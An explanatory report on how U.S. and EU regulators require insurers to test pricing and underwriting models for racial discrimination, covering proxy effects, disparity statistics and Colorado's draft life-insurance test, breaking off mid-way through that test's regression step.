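# Discrimination Tests for Insurance Algorithms and What They Show About AI Audits

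## What is unfair discrimination in insurance, and why test algorithms for it?

U.S. insurers use statistical models to decide whom to cover, what to charge and which claims to examine more closely. Since 2021, several state regulators have told insurers to test these models, and the consumer data they use, for unfair discrimination. In insurance law, that term means treating people differently without a legally accepted justification. The tests mostly compare outcomes across racial groups. They are hard to design, partly because insurers normally charge people different prices and partly because they generally do not record their customers' race.

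### How insurers sort people

Underwriting is deciding whether to offer someone cover and on what terms. Rating sets the price, or premium. In claims handling, the insurer investigates a loss and then pays or refuses the claim.

An insurer has to set a premium before it knows what the policy will cost, so it estimates the cost. The largest part of a home insurance premium is typically the expected loss, according to *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators write model laws. The premium also covers the costs of settling claims and running the business, plus a profit margin. Insurers refine the estimate with rating factors, which are characteristics of the person or property associated with higher or lower losses. For example, clay tiles resist fire better than shingles,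 so the owner of a tiled house usually pays less.

An insurer that ignored differences in risk would overcharge its safer customers. Some would leave for a competitor, and the riskier ones would stay at a price too low to cover their claims. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is the main practical argument for letting insurers charge different people different prices.

### Equal risks and protected traits

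Nearly every state requires that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In this actuarial sense, discrimination is unfair when price differences don't match differences in expected losses and expenses, so that people who pose the same risk pay different amounts. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022) gives the example of an insurer that charges owners of red cars more although its data show no extra cost. This is unfair discrimination even if red cars are equally common in every racial group.

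That definition does not mention race. The NAIC's *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2020), a template that states adapt, forbids unfair discrimination in life insurance rates between individuals "of the same class and equal expectation of life". A separate clause bars insurers from refusing or limiting cover because of race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, but it does not mention price. In *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance* (2022), Gale, Logue and colleagues report that as of 2012 only 17 states expressly prohibited life insurers from using race to set premiums and payouts. They knew of no insurer that still used race this way.

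Civil-rights law instead restricts treating people differently based on traits, such as race or sex, that define protected classes. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people worse because of such a trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has unequal effects. In a disparate impact case, the person suing must first show that the practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant can then respond that the practice serves a legitimate interest. The claim may still succeed if another practice would serve that interest without the effect. As of 2022, Chibanda knew of no insurer found to have violated the disparate impact rule.

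Insurance pricing can be fair in the actuarial sense but open to challenge in the civil-rights sense. Young drivers, for example, pay more for car insurance than older ones. If a minority group is younger than the population as a whole, its members will pay more on average, even though the insurer charges every 20-year-old the same. The actuarial standard allows this, but under a disparate impact rule the insurer would have to defend its use of age, and might well succeed.

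The term "proxy discrimination" has no agreed definition in insurance. The main trade association for home and car insurers uses it only when a company deliberately picks a neutral-looking variable as a cover for race, and the National Council of Insurance Legislators also required intent in its 2021 definition. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, includes unintended effects too. The difference matters for testing because comparing a model's outputs can show that a variable works as a stand-in for race, but not why anyone chose it.

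### From race-based premiums to outside data

Life insurers once explicitly used race to set prices. Prudential began selling small burial policies in the 1870s, at first on the same terms to Black and white customers. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) traces the change to a March 1881 memo from the company's secretary, who told agents that Black adults would get one-third less cover for the same weekly premium, citing "excessive mortality". After Massachusetts banned race-based life insurance rates in 1884, the companies stopped soliciting Black customers there. In 1896, Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, published a study that attributed Black people's higher death rates to innate racial traits.

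Gale and colleagues put the gap in life expectancy between white and non-white Americans at about 14.6 years at the start of the twentieth century, so a race-based premium could satisfy the actuarial standard. But the same companies often charged men and women the same rates, although women had lower mortality at every age, and they did not vary the rates for Black customers by health, job or income. This makes it hard to explain the practice by differences in mortality alone. Metropolitan Life dropped race-based rates for some new policies in 1948, and by the early 1960s the industry had a standard mortality table that merged the races. The life insurers' trade body, ACLI (2020), says the last race-based policy was sold in the 1980s. It counts 90 companies that settled lawsuits over 14.8 million policies in the early 2000s.

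Property insurers discriminated by neighbourhood through redlining, which means refusing or restricting cover in an area for reasons other than cost or risk. The Chicago Fed's *How FAIR Plans Confronted Redlining in America* (2023) describes a federal panel's 1968 survey of poor areas in six large cities, where over 40 percent of businessmen and nearly 30 percent of homeowners had serious problems with property insurance. Congress responded by backing state plans that offered cover to owners private insurers had turned away.

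A decade later, advisory committees to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights ran something close to a modern discrimination test in Chicago. They found that private insurers wrote less business in ZIP codes with larger minority populations, even after controlling for rates of fire and theft. Fire and theft made up almost 75 percent of what homeowners' insurers paid out in the city, so the committees had controlled for most, but not all, of the insured risk.

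In later decades, credit-based insurance scores, which predict insurance claims from a person's credit history, became common in car and home insurance, and Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission whether they acted as a proxy for race. The FTC (2007) found that scores are distributed differently among racial and ethnic groups, which probably affects what each group pays on average. Insurers had no race data, so FTC staff added it from Social Security and Census records and a match on Hispanic surnames. The proxy effect was 1.1 percent for African-Americans and 0.7 percent for Hispanics, which the agency considered small, and within each group people with higher scores filed fewer claims. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted risk well while narrowing the racial gaps.

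Consumer groups were furious. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center accused the agency of playing down its own findings on racial impact. The two sides were largely answering different questions. The agency's small percentages measure how far scores substitute for race, while the critics objected to the scores' unequal effect, whatever its source.

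Insurers have since started using a much wider range of data. Regulators call these data external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS). They come from outside the usual application and supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors such as medical history and prescription records. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*, the 2021 statute behind the most ambitious testing effort, lists credit scores, purchasing habits, social media habits, education, occupation and court records as examples. Regulators reviewing a rate filing traditionally check whether each factor predicts losses. A factor can pass that check even when part of its predictive power comes from race, and regulators can't detect this by reading the list of inputs.

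### Why deleting race does not remove it

A hypothetical life insurer has 10,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. For each applicant, it can learn whether their medical history is clear or flagged for a serious condition, and whether a score that a vendor computes from shopping and credit records is high or low.

| Group | Medical history | Outside score | Applicants | Expected yearly claims | Approved |
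|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clear | high | 3,200 | $300 | 97% |
| A | clear | low | 800 | $400 | 87% |
| A | flagged | high | 800 | $800 | 62% |
| A | flagged | low | 200 | $900 | 52% |
| B | clear | high | 600 | $300 | 97% |
| B | clear | low | 2,400 | $400 | 87% |
| B | flagged | high | 400 | $800 | 62% |
| B | flagged | low | 1,600 | $900 | 52% |

In both groups, a flagged history adds $500 a year to expected claims and a low score adds $100. Among people with the same history and score, race makes no difference to expected claims. Group B has more flagged histories (40 percent versus 20) and more low scores (80 percent versus 20).

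Now suppose the insurer wants to spare applicants the medical questions, so it sets prices using only the score, without seeing race. High scorers cost it $420 on average and low scorers $580, so it charges those amounts, leaving expenses and profit aside. The score itself accounts for only $100 of the $160 difference. The other $60 comes from the mix of groups in each pool. Most low scorers belong to group B, whose members cost $100 more at any given score because of their medical histories, and the insurer has no other way to account for that. A group A applicant with a low score costs the insurer $500 on average but pays $580.

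Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, write the general relation as a formula. For groups *d*, it comes to

μ(X) = Σ μ(X, d) · P(d | X)

where X is the information the insurer uses, μ(X, d) is the average cost of people from group *d* with that information, and P(d | X) is the share of such people who belong to group *d*. For low scorers the sum is 0.2 × $500 + 0.8 × $600 = $580. Race has gone from the inputs, but the racial make-up of each pool still weights the price. Wüthrich (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, accordingly rejects simply disregarding protected traits as a solution.

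The score here is a proxy, a variable that predicts cost partly because it correlates with membership in a protected class. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) gives two conditions that must both hold for the problem to arise. Expected cost must depend on the protected trait given the insurer's other information, and that other information must reveal something about the trait. If the insurer goes back to asking about medical history, for instance, the first condition fails because race no longer adds anything to the prediction, and the low-score surcharge drops to its proper $100.

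For cases where insurers can't get the missing information, Lindholm and colleagues proposed another repair in 2022. Insurers would estimate costs separately for each group and then average the estimates with the same weights for everyone, such as the groups' shares of the whole population. With equal weights, the premiums in the invented example become $450 and $550. Zhang and colleagues call this the discrimination-free price. One drawback is that somebody needs data on race to calculate it.

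A model can also go wrong because of what it predicts. Chibanda describes an algorithm from the health company Optum that picked out patients for extra care. It did not use race either, but it used past health spending as an input. Black patients typically spent less than white patients, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than they were.

### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a difference between groups in an outcome such as approval or price. The invented insurer uses medical history and the score to decide whom to approve, and it approves 88 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B. The disparity is 13 percentage points (88 minus 75). This is easy to confuse with the relative difference, which is that group B's approval rate is about 15 percent lower than group A's.

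Some of the gap reflects medical history. Regression can separate that part out. It fits an equation that predicts an outcome from several factors at once, choosing the numbers that bring the predictions closest to the data. For approvals, in percentage points, it gives

approval rate = 95 − 6 × (group B) − 35 × (flagged history)

where each factor in brackets equals 1 if it applies to the person and 0 if it does not. The numbers 6 and 35, with their minus signs, are coefficients. A coefficient is the difference in the outcome that goes with a factor while the other factors in the equation stay the same. Medical history serves here as a control variable, a factor that the analyst includes so as to compare people who are alike in that respect. Between applicants with the same history, then, a gap of 6 points remains. This is the conditional disparity: what is left after accounting for a chosen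 list of permitted factors.

If the analyst adds the outside score as a second control, the coefficient on group B falls to zero, because the insurer treats people with the same history and score alike. So the disparity for the same model and applicants is 13 points, 6 points or zero, depending on the controls. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) states more generally that a rule of equal conditional averages requires equal group averages if no factors are permitted, but requires only that the insurer leave out the protected trait if every input is permitted. An insurer that could add the disputed data to the controls would therefore pass without changing its model.

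The coefficient also depends on chance, since another 10,000 applicants from the same population would give a slightly different one. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Here it is about 0.7 points, so a coefficient of 6 is far larger than chance would produce. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero, and here it is practically zero. With only 400 applicants and the same approval rates, the standard error would be about 3.6 points and the p-value just under 0.1, which most statisticians would regard as weak evidence. With a million applicants, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points would have a p-value of about 0.005. A small p-value means that a gap is probably real, but not that it is large enough to matter.

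Regression also shows the proxy effect from the pricing example. If the analyst predicts claims from the score alone, the coefficient on a low score is $160. Adding race lowers it to $100, and some methods of detecting proxies look for such a shift. These coefficients do not establish causes. Chibanda points out that actuarial models capture correlation, and that the randomised experiments that would establish causes are impractical in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies.

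### Equal prices or equal averages

Suppose the invented insurer fully meets the actuarial standard, using both medical history and the score to charge each applicant exactly their expected cost. Two people with the same risk pay the same price, whatever their group, but group A still pays $420 on average and group B $580. To bring both averages to $500 while keeping the price differences for history and score, the insurer would have to charge everyone in group A $80 above cost and everyone in group B $80 below it. An applicant in group A would then pay $160 more than one in group B with an identical record because of race, which is plainly disparate treatment.

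Whenever premiums equal expected costs, groups pay the same average premium only if they have the same average expected cost, which they usually do not. Wüthrich uses a pricing model free of proxy discrimination to question whether rules requiring equal average premiums across groups suit insurance at all. But there is a serious case for such rules. Heen notes that by the second half of the twentieth century most researchers attributed group differences in mortality largely to environmental, social and behavioural factors. A premium that tracks those differences charges more to the people who already suffer from them.

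A flat premium of $500 for everyone would meet both demands, but it would ignore risk. An applicant with a clear history and a high score, who costs $300 to insure, would have good reason to buy elsewhere or go without insurance. Ireland's private health insurers charge everyone on the same plan the same premium, a system called community rating. Boonen and colleagues warn that fairness across that market may suffer if the scheme that evens out risks between insurers does not work.

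## Which regulators require testing, and how far has each got?

Colorado, New York and the NAIC have told insurers to look for unfair discrimination in their models, but none has a fixed numerical test in force. Colorado comes closest, with a statute and a binding regulation that both presuppose a test. Its Division of Insurance drafted one in 2023 but has not adopted it. New York describes a method in guidance and lets insurers set the numbers. Many other states have adopted an NAIC text on how insurers should manage AI in general.

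These instruments carry different legal weight. A regulator can penalise an insurer for breaking a binding rule. Guidance sets out how the regulator interprets existing laws, and an examination tool helps a state's examiners question a company about its systems.

| Instrument | Kind | What it involves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 21-169 (2021) | Binding statute | Bans unfair discrimination and orders the regulator to write testing rules | In force |
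| Colorado, Regulation 10-1-1 (2023, amended 2025) | Binding rule | Governance of outside data and models, with a description of the required tests | In force, except that insurers may omit the description |
| Colorado, draft testing regulation (2023) | Proposal | A numerical test for life insurers | Not in force |
| New York, Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) | Guidance | A three-step assessment with no fixed limits | In effect since July 2024 |
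| NAIC model bulletin (2023) | Guidance, state by state | A written programme for managing AI | In 23 states and Washington, D.C., by early 2026 |
| NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool | Examination tool | A common way to examine insurers' AI governance | On trial in 12 states, with a wider scope since September |
| Connecticut, ongoing testing | Proposal | Repeated testing of AI in underwriting and claims | Published in December 2026 |
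| California, survey | Information-gathering | Answers to questions, not a test | November 2026 |

### Colorado's definition

SB 21-169 is codified in the Colorado Revised Statutes under the heading *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*. It bans insurers from unfairly discriminating in any insurance practice on the basis of race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It also bans them from using outside data, or models that draw on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates on those grounds. This second ban applies "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", who heads the Division, so much of its practical effect depends on those rules.

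The statute's definition of unfair discrimination includes any use of outside data, or of a model fed by them, that meets three conditions:

1. The data or model correlates with one of the protected traits.
2. Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group concerned.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

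The list does not include intent, so a Colorado insurer that picked a variable in good faith can still break the law. Many other states, by contrast, prohibit insurers from *intentionally* using proxies for protected classes, according to the American Academy of Actuaries.

The correlation requirement excludes very little, since in a large dataset most facts about people correlate at least slightly with one of nine traits. The result therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions, and neither has a numerical threshold. For example, there is no set amount by which an outcome must be worse to count as disproportionate. The last condition also can't be read literally, because an outcome and a correlation are different kinds of quantity and one can't exceed the other. The natural reading is that a group may fare worse, but only as far as its higher expected costs justify.

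Even on this reading, the definition leaves a hard case that a testing rule would have to settle. When the invented insurer priced on the outside score alone, $60 of its $160 surcharge for low scorers reflected the mix of groups among them. A regulator could call the $60 excessive because it depends on the score standing in for the group. The insurer could reply that low scorers do cost $160 more on average, so the surcharge matches its losses.

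The definition allows some unequal outcomes, so it does not require equal average prices. But it is stricter than the traditional actuarial standard, under which a factor that predicts losses is usually acceptable.

Legislators limited what insurers must test. Insurers do not have to ask anyone about race or the other traits. Life insurers do not have to test medical information, family history or occupation where these bear directly on mortality, unless the information is included in testing a model that also uses outside data. The law does not apply to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial policies, but it does cover small business owners' and general liability policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less.

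The same statute requires the commissioner, when making the rules, to hold public meetings for each type of insurance, consider whether a rule could threaten insurers' solvency, and set out how a company can demonstrate "to the extent practicable" that it has tested its data and models. The rules must give insurers a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model and let them use data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared.

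Outsiders will see little of what insurers submit. The statute treats the documents as trade secrets, exempts them from public-records requests and keeps them out of private lawsuits. The commissioner may publish aggregated or de-identified data but does not have to. For a few years, the Division also had to report annually to legislators on any changes in insurance rates caused by the bans, but that requirement was due to expire in July 2025.

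### A reporting duty without a test

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with governance, meaning how a company organises and supervises its own use of data. Its Regulation 10-1-1 took effect for life insurers on 14 November 2023. The Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended it to private car insurers and health benefit plans from 15 October 2025.

Insurers that use outside data must maintain a framework designed to determine whether that use could result in unfair discrimination with respect to race. This requirement omits the other eight traits covered by the statutory ban. Boards must oversee the framework. Insurers must also keep an inventory of their data sources and models, explain any material changes to it, watch for drift in model performance, and give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. An insurer that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible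 for it.

The regulation defines external consumer data differently for each type of insurance. For life insurers, the definition excludes occupations that bear directly on mortality, and for health insurers, it excludes medical records. For car insurers, it expressly includes telematics, the driving data that a phone or a device in the car records. An article in Actuarial Review points out that this brings usage-based insurance, where driving behaviour affects the price, within the rules. When outside data or models inform a health insurer's decision to refuse or modify care, a medical provider acting for the insurer must have final responsibility for that decision.

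Each year insurers send the Division a summary of no more than ten pages, in which an officer attests that the company complies. An insurer that can't attest to this must submit a plan to fix the problem. Insurers that use no outside data only have to confirm that they use none. Penalties range from fines to the loss of a licence.

Section 5.A.11 of the regulation requires insurers to document their quantitative testing, including the methods, assumptions, results and any corrective steps. But it refers specifically to testing "pursuant to requirements established by the Division", and the Division has not established any. Its 2023 *Draft Proposed Algorithm and Predictive Model Quantitative Testing Regulation*, which would require life insurers to estimate race and compare outcomes against fixed limits, is still a draft.

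The Division issued Bulletin B-10.004 in October 2024 to answer life insurers' questions about what they had to report. In the *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) of 22 October 2025, it excused life insurers from describing their tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but said it expected a description in later ones. The Division dropped that expectation when it reissued the bulletin again on 10 June 2026. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the insurance services company ResourcePro, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts testing rules for it. The first full compliance reports from car and health insurers were due on 1 July 2026, three weeks after the June reissue.

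The Division first excused insurers for particular years and then indefinitely, which suggests that it no longer had a date in mind for a rule. It had not adopted a testing rule by early December 2026.

Colorado's law remains in force despite the waiver, which only lets insurers leave one item out of an annual report. They must still run the governance framework, supervise their vendors and avoid unfair discrimination, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's model without waiting for a testing rule. A company can also test by a method it chooses, but it cannot show that it has passed the state's test.

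The Division's October 2025 bulletin doesn't explain the delay. The closest thing to an explanation comes from lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher. In *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) wrote that Colorado was "grappling" with how to prescribe suitable statistical measures of unfair discrimination. The industry also wanted a different approach. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) reports that ACLI, the life insurers' trade body, presented an alternative draft on 17 June 2024, almost nine months after the Division released its own.

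Colorado's statute probably slowed the work as well. Separate consultations for each type of insurance take time, and in mid-2024 the Division was already consulting on car and health insurance while still trying to finish the life insurance test. The evidence does not show which of these plausible causes mattered most.

### New York's three steps

In 2019, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) published guidance on outside data in life insurance underwriting. On 11 July 2024, it adopted Circular Letter No. 7, which applies to all types of insurance, but only to underwriting and pricing. Colorado's statute also covers marketing and claims, but New York's letter covers AI systems whether or not they use outside data, so an insurer can't avoid it by using only traditional information in a complex model.

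The letter creates no new law. The law firm Debevoise explains in *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data by Insurers* (2024) that DFS uses circular letters to tell insurers how it interprets existing statutes and regulations. The letters often indicate what the department will enforce, and courts have historically given its interpretations some deference. An insurer that ignored the letter would still risk a case under New York's existing bans on discrimination. DFS also has the power to examine insurers' models.

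The department expects insurers to work through the following assessment:

1. Check whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on people of a protected class, or on customers who are similarly situated. If there is no prima facie sign of one, meaning nothing that would establish it unless rebutted, the assessment can end.
2. If there is such a sign, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, change how the data or model is used and begin again.
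3. If there is a good explanation, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still reasonably meet the business need. If one exists, adopt it and return to the beginning. If not, keep managing the model's risks and repeat the search at least once a year.

This closely resembles a disparate impact lawsuit, except that the insurer takes every role and does so before anyone has complained. Alvarez and colleagues say it is unusual to require insurers to assess a model before using it, since other rules and guidance prohibited discriminatory outcomes without requiring this advance clearance.

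For the invented insurer, the assessment would begin with the 13-point gap between the approval rates of groups A and B. It could then explain the gap by pointing out that medical history and the outside score both predict claims. That would still not be enough. It would have to look for, say, a different score that predicted claims about as well with a smaller gap. (Whether regulators should insist on such a search is a separate argument.)

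DFS encourages insurers to use several statistical measures. Here is what each would be for the same insurer. All the figures concern approvals except the standardised mean difference, which assumes everyone pays their exact expected cost.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Approval rate of group B divided by that of group A | 75% ÷ 88% = 0.85 |
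| Denial odds ratio | Odds of refusal in group B divided by the odds in group A | (25/75) ÷ (12/88) = 2.4 |
| Marginal effect | Change in the chance of a bad outcome when one variable changes | A low score instead of a high one adds 10 points to the chance of refusal |
| Standardised mean difference | Gap in average outcome divided by the typical spread within groups | $160 ÷ $227 = 0.7 |
| Z-test or t-test | Gap divided by its standard error | 13 ÷ 0.78 = about 17, far more than chance would produce |
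| Drivers of disparity | How much of the gap each variable accounts for | Medical history 7 points, outside score 6 points |

The 0.85 and the 2.4 describe the same decisions. The 0.85 alone might suggest that group B does nearly as well as group A, while the 2.4 makes refusal look more than twice as likely for group B. Group B's refusal rate is 25 percent and group A's is 12 percent, so "more than twice as likely" is roughly right, but odds ratios exaggerate the gap in refusal rates when refusals are common. Reporting several measures makes it harder for an insurer to show only the flattering one.

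The measures also serve different purposes. A z-test indicates whether a gap is likely to be real. Analysts can use regression coefficients or Shapley values to find which variables drive the disparity, and an insurer might then replace those variables. Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging what each input adds when the inputs enter in different orders.

DFS declined to set a threshold for how large a gap is too large. In response to comments, it left insurers to choose the "sufficiency thresholds and standards of proof" that suit the product and the use. Two insurers with identical gaps could therefore reach opposite conclusions at the first step, and only one would go on to justify its model and search for alternatives. DFS can ask for the documents and challenge a lenient choice, but it has no number in the letter to cite.

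### Testing for traits nobody records

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) now expects insurers to check for unequal effects by race, colour, creed and national origin. This is awkward for insurers because DFS has long restricted questions about those traits on insurance forms.

The final letter deals with this by limiting the assessment to classes whose members insurers can identify from data they already have, or can reasonably infer using "accepted statistical methodologies". DFS does not expect insurers to collect more data from customers. Alvarez and colleagues note that the letter mentions BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, but does not endorse any method. Colorado's draft instead prescribes BIFSG, a version that also uses first names.

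In practice, this limits which groups insurers can test for under the letter. New York's protected classes include disability, marital status and victims of domestic violence, and most of these are hard to infer from a name and address. Debevoise concluded that the quantitative testing would probably cover only race, and perhaps sex. An insurer could complete every step for race without learning anything about how its model treats disabled applicants.

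DFS also softened its treatment of proxies after consultation. The January 2024 draft would have required insurers to show that their outside data did not serve as proxies for unlawful discrimination. The final version has them evaluate how far the data correlate with protected classes in ways that may result in discrimination, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). If they find such a correlation, they must consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires the data.

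Lawyers can still disagree about what counts as a proxy. On a broad reading, any variable that correlates with race is a proxy, even if it predicts losses well on its own. Debevoise prefers a narrower reading, in which a variable is a proxy only if its predictive power comes largely from its link to the protected class. The narrower reading seems more workable because many useful variables correlate with race, but DFS has not stated it in those terms.

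Insurers should test a system before launching it and again after any material change. It is less clear how often they should test in between. Debevoise describes a duty to test at least once a year, while Mayer Brown and Alvarez and colleagues report a "regular cadence". The yearly interval clearly applies to the search for less discriminatory alternatives, and annual testing is one of the things an insurer's documents may describe.

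In addition to statistical testing, an insurer must be able to explain how its system operates and why a variable is logically related to a person's risk. It can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product is fair, or cite the vendor's trade secrets to justify giving a customer a vague reason for an adverse decision. Documents that insurers submit get less protection than in Colorado. DFS does not guarantee confidentiality, and a company has to request an exception from New York's freedom of information law.

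### The NAIC's bulletin and evaluation tool

In December 2023 the NAIC approved a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that each state can choose to adopt. The bulletin explains how regulators can apply powers they already have. It calls on insurers to maintain a written programme to ensure that their AI systems comply with existing law, and lists the kinds of information a regulator may request in an investigation. Unlike New York's letter, it covers every stage of the insurance business, including claims.

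States adopted the bulletin quickly. Twelve states and Washington, D.C., had done so by the end of June 2024, according to Mayer Brown. By early 2026 the total was 23 states and Washington, D.C., according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Part of the appeal is surely that a state can adopt the bulletin without passing a statute or deciding how much disparity is acceptable. But the number of adoptions is a poor measure of how many insurers have tested for discrimination. A well-documented programme may include good tests, or it may mainly show that a company has assigned responsibilities and written procedures.

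The NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool is meant to give examiners in different states a common method for reviewing an insurer's AI governance and risk management. In *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, Hilton describes heavy criticism from trade groups and a plan to pilot the tool with ten insurers, then evaluate the pilot to refine the tool. Twelve states went on to pilot it in 2026.

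At the NAIC's summer meeting in August, regulators discussed bringing AI governance into their examinations of insurers, according to *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) on the news site PYMNTS. On 17 September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association was broadening the pilot amid growing concern about the technology within the AI industry.

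Examiners can use the tool to find out that an insurer has no discrimination tests, or that nobody acts on the results. The tool does not provide an agreed way to estimate race or a limit that separates a pass from a fail, both of which Colorado still lacks.

### New proposals in Connecticut and California

Connecticut may go further than the model bulletin. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) is the state's version of the bulletin, with an added annual certification by insurers based in the state. In December 2026 the state proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, which concerns control as much as fairness. New York's assessment doesn't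 include claims; it covers only underwriting and pricing.

California's step in November 2026 was a survey, which insurers do not pass or fail. A survey can help a regulator learn which systems companies use before it writes a rule.

### Europe's rules for life and health insurance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk when insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for possible biases, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Insurers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act sets no numerical limit on disparities between groups. It allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions where they need it to detect and correct bias,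 whereas the US mandates mostly rely on estimates of such data. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Federal opposition and the insurance shield

The US federal government has been moving in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. An order in December 2025 targeted state AI laws and singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (not SB 21-169). Six months later, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were nonetheless increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled. That same month, two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill to stop states from regulating the development of AI (Rozen and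 Shepardson, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*, 2026).

State insurance rules have some protection from federal law that other state AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal ban on state AI rules might therefore leave SB 21-169 in force, and a ban limited to state rules on AI *development* might not cover an insurer's use of a model. The president's instructions to federal agencies do not repeal a state's insurance code either. But because the protection is statutory, Congress could remove it for AI by saying so clearly, and it does not cover a state rule that violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

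## How does Colorado's draft test work, step by step?

Colorado's draft test has no legal force, but it is specific enough for a life insurer to run most of it on its own records. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out the procedure. The Division released it on 27 September 2023 and took comments until 26 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). An insurer that uses external consumer data in underwriting would have to:

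1. Estimate the race or ethnicity of its applicants from their names and addresses with BIFSG, in four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white.
2. Fit a logistic regression to its approvals and a linear regression to its premiums, using estimated race and up to five control variables.
3. Stop if the p-value for a group's disparity is .05 or more.
4. Stop if the disparity is under 5 percentage points for approvals, or under 5 percent for premiums.
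5. Otherwise, test each external variable and fix any that contributes to the disparity.
6. Report the results to the Division every year.

The limits in step 4 are the largest disparities the draft allows without further action. The test covers only race and ethnicity. According to the actuarial firm Milliman in *Protecting consumers* (2024), this is because a statistical method exists for inferring them from data insurers commonly hold.

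### Which data bring an insurer into the test

Under the draft, an insurer has to test only if it uses external consumer data. The definition of such data includes any risk score that the insurer or a vendor derives from them, so an insurer can't avoid testing by buying a finished score. The draft treats traditional underwriting factors separately, but similar facts about a person can fall into either category.

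| Subject | External data | Traditional factors |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Credit history, home ownership | Income and assets stated on the application |
| Work | Occupations with no direct relationship to mortality or illness | Occupations with such a relationship |
| Courts | Civil judgments, court records | Adult felony convictions directly related to mortality or illness |
| Health | Biometric data, readings from connected devices | Medical and family history, prescription records, data from MIB (a service through which insurers share medical information) |

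An insurer that built a complex model using only prescription records and driving offences would therefore not have to run the test. If it added one credit variable, it would have to test the decisions made with that model.

It is less clear whether location counts as external data. The statute's list of external data includes it, as shown in the Colorado Division of Insurance's slides, *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023). The draft regulation's list omits it, but that list only gives examples, so location might still count. However, the draft also treats answers on the application as traditional, and applicants give their address there. This is a strange thing to leave open, given how closely neighbourhood and race are linked in much of the US.

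In a letter of 26 October 2023, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) argued for a narrower definition. It warned that the draft might cover tools for checking an applicant's identity, which insurers use to prevent fraud and money laundering, not to judge risk. It also asked the Division to list medical claims data as a traditional factor and suggested adding electronic health records. The Academy thought only the company selling the policy should test, not reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. A reinsurer may assess an individual applicant before agreeing to share the risk, but its price does not change what that applicant pays.

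### Comparing approvals

The insurer starts with everyone who has applied since it first adopted external data, except applicants for whom it did not use that data. The first test would have covered applications through the end of 2023, and each later test would have added another year.

The dataset seems to keep growing, because the draft's reporting rules require the total number of applications since the insurer adopted external data. If so, decisions a model made before the insurer fixed it would stay in the test for years, and the measured disparity would fall only gradually. The American Academy of Actuaries asked whether later tests would cover only the latest year's policies.

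Logistic regression is the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome. It fits the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted chance of approval between 0 and 100 percent:

log(A / (1 − A)) = a + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × Asian Pacific Islander + controls

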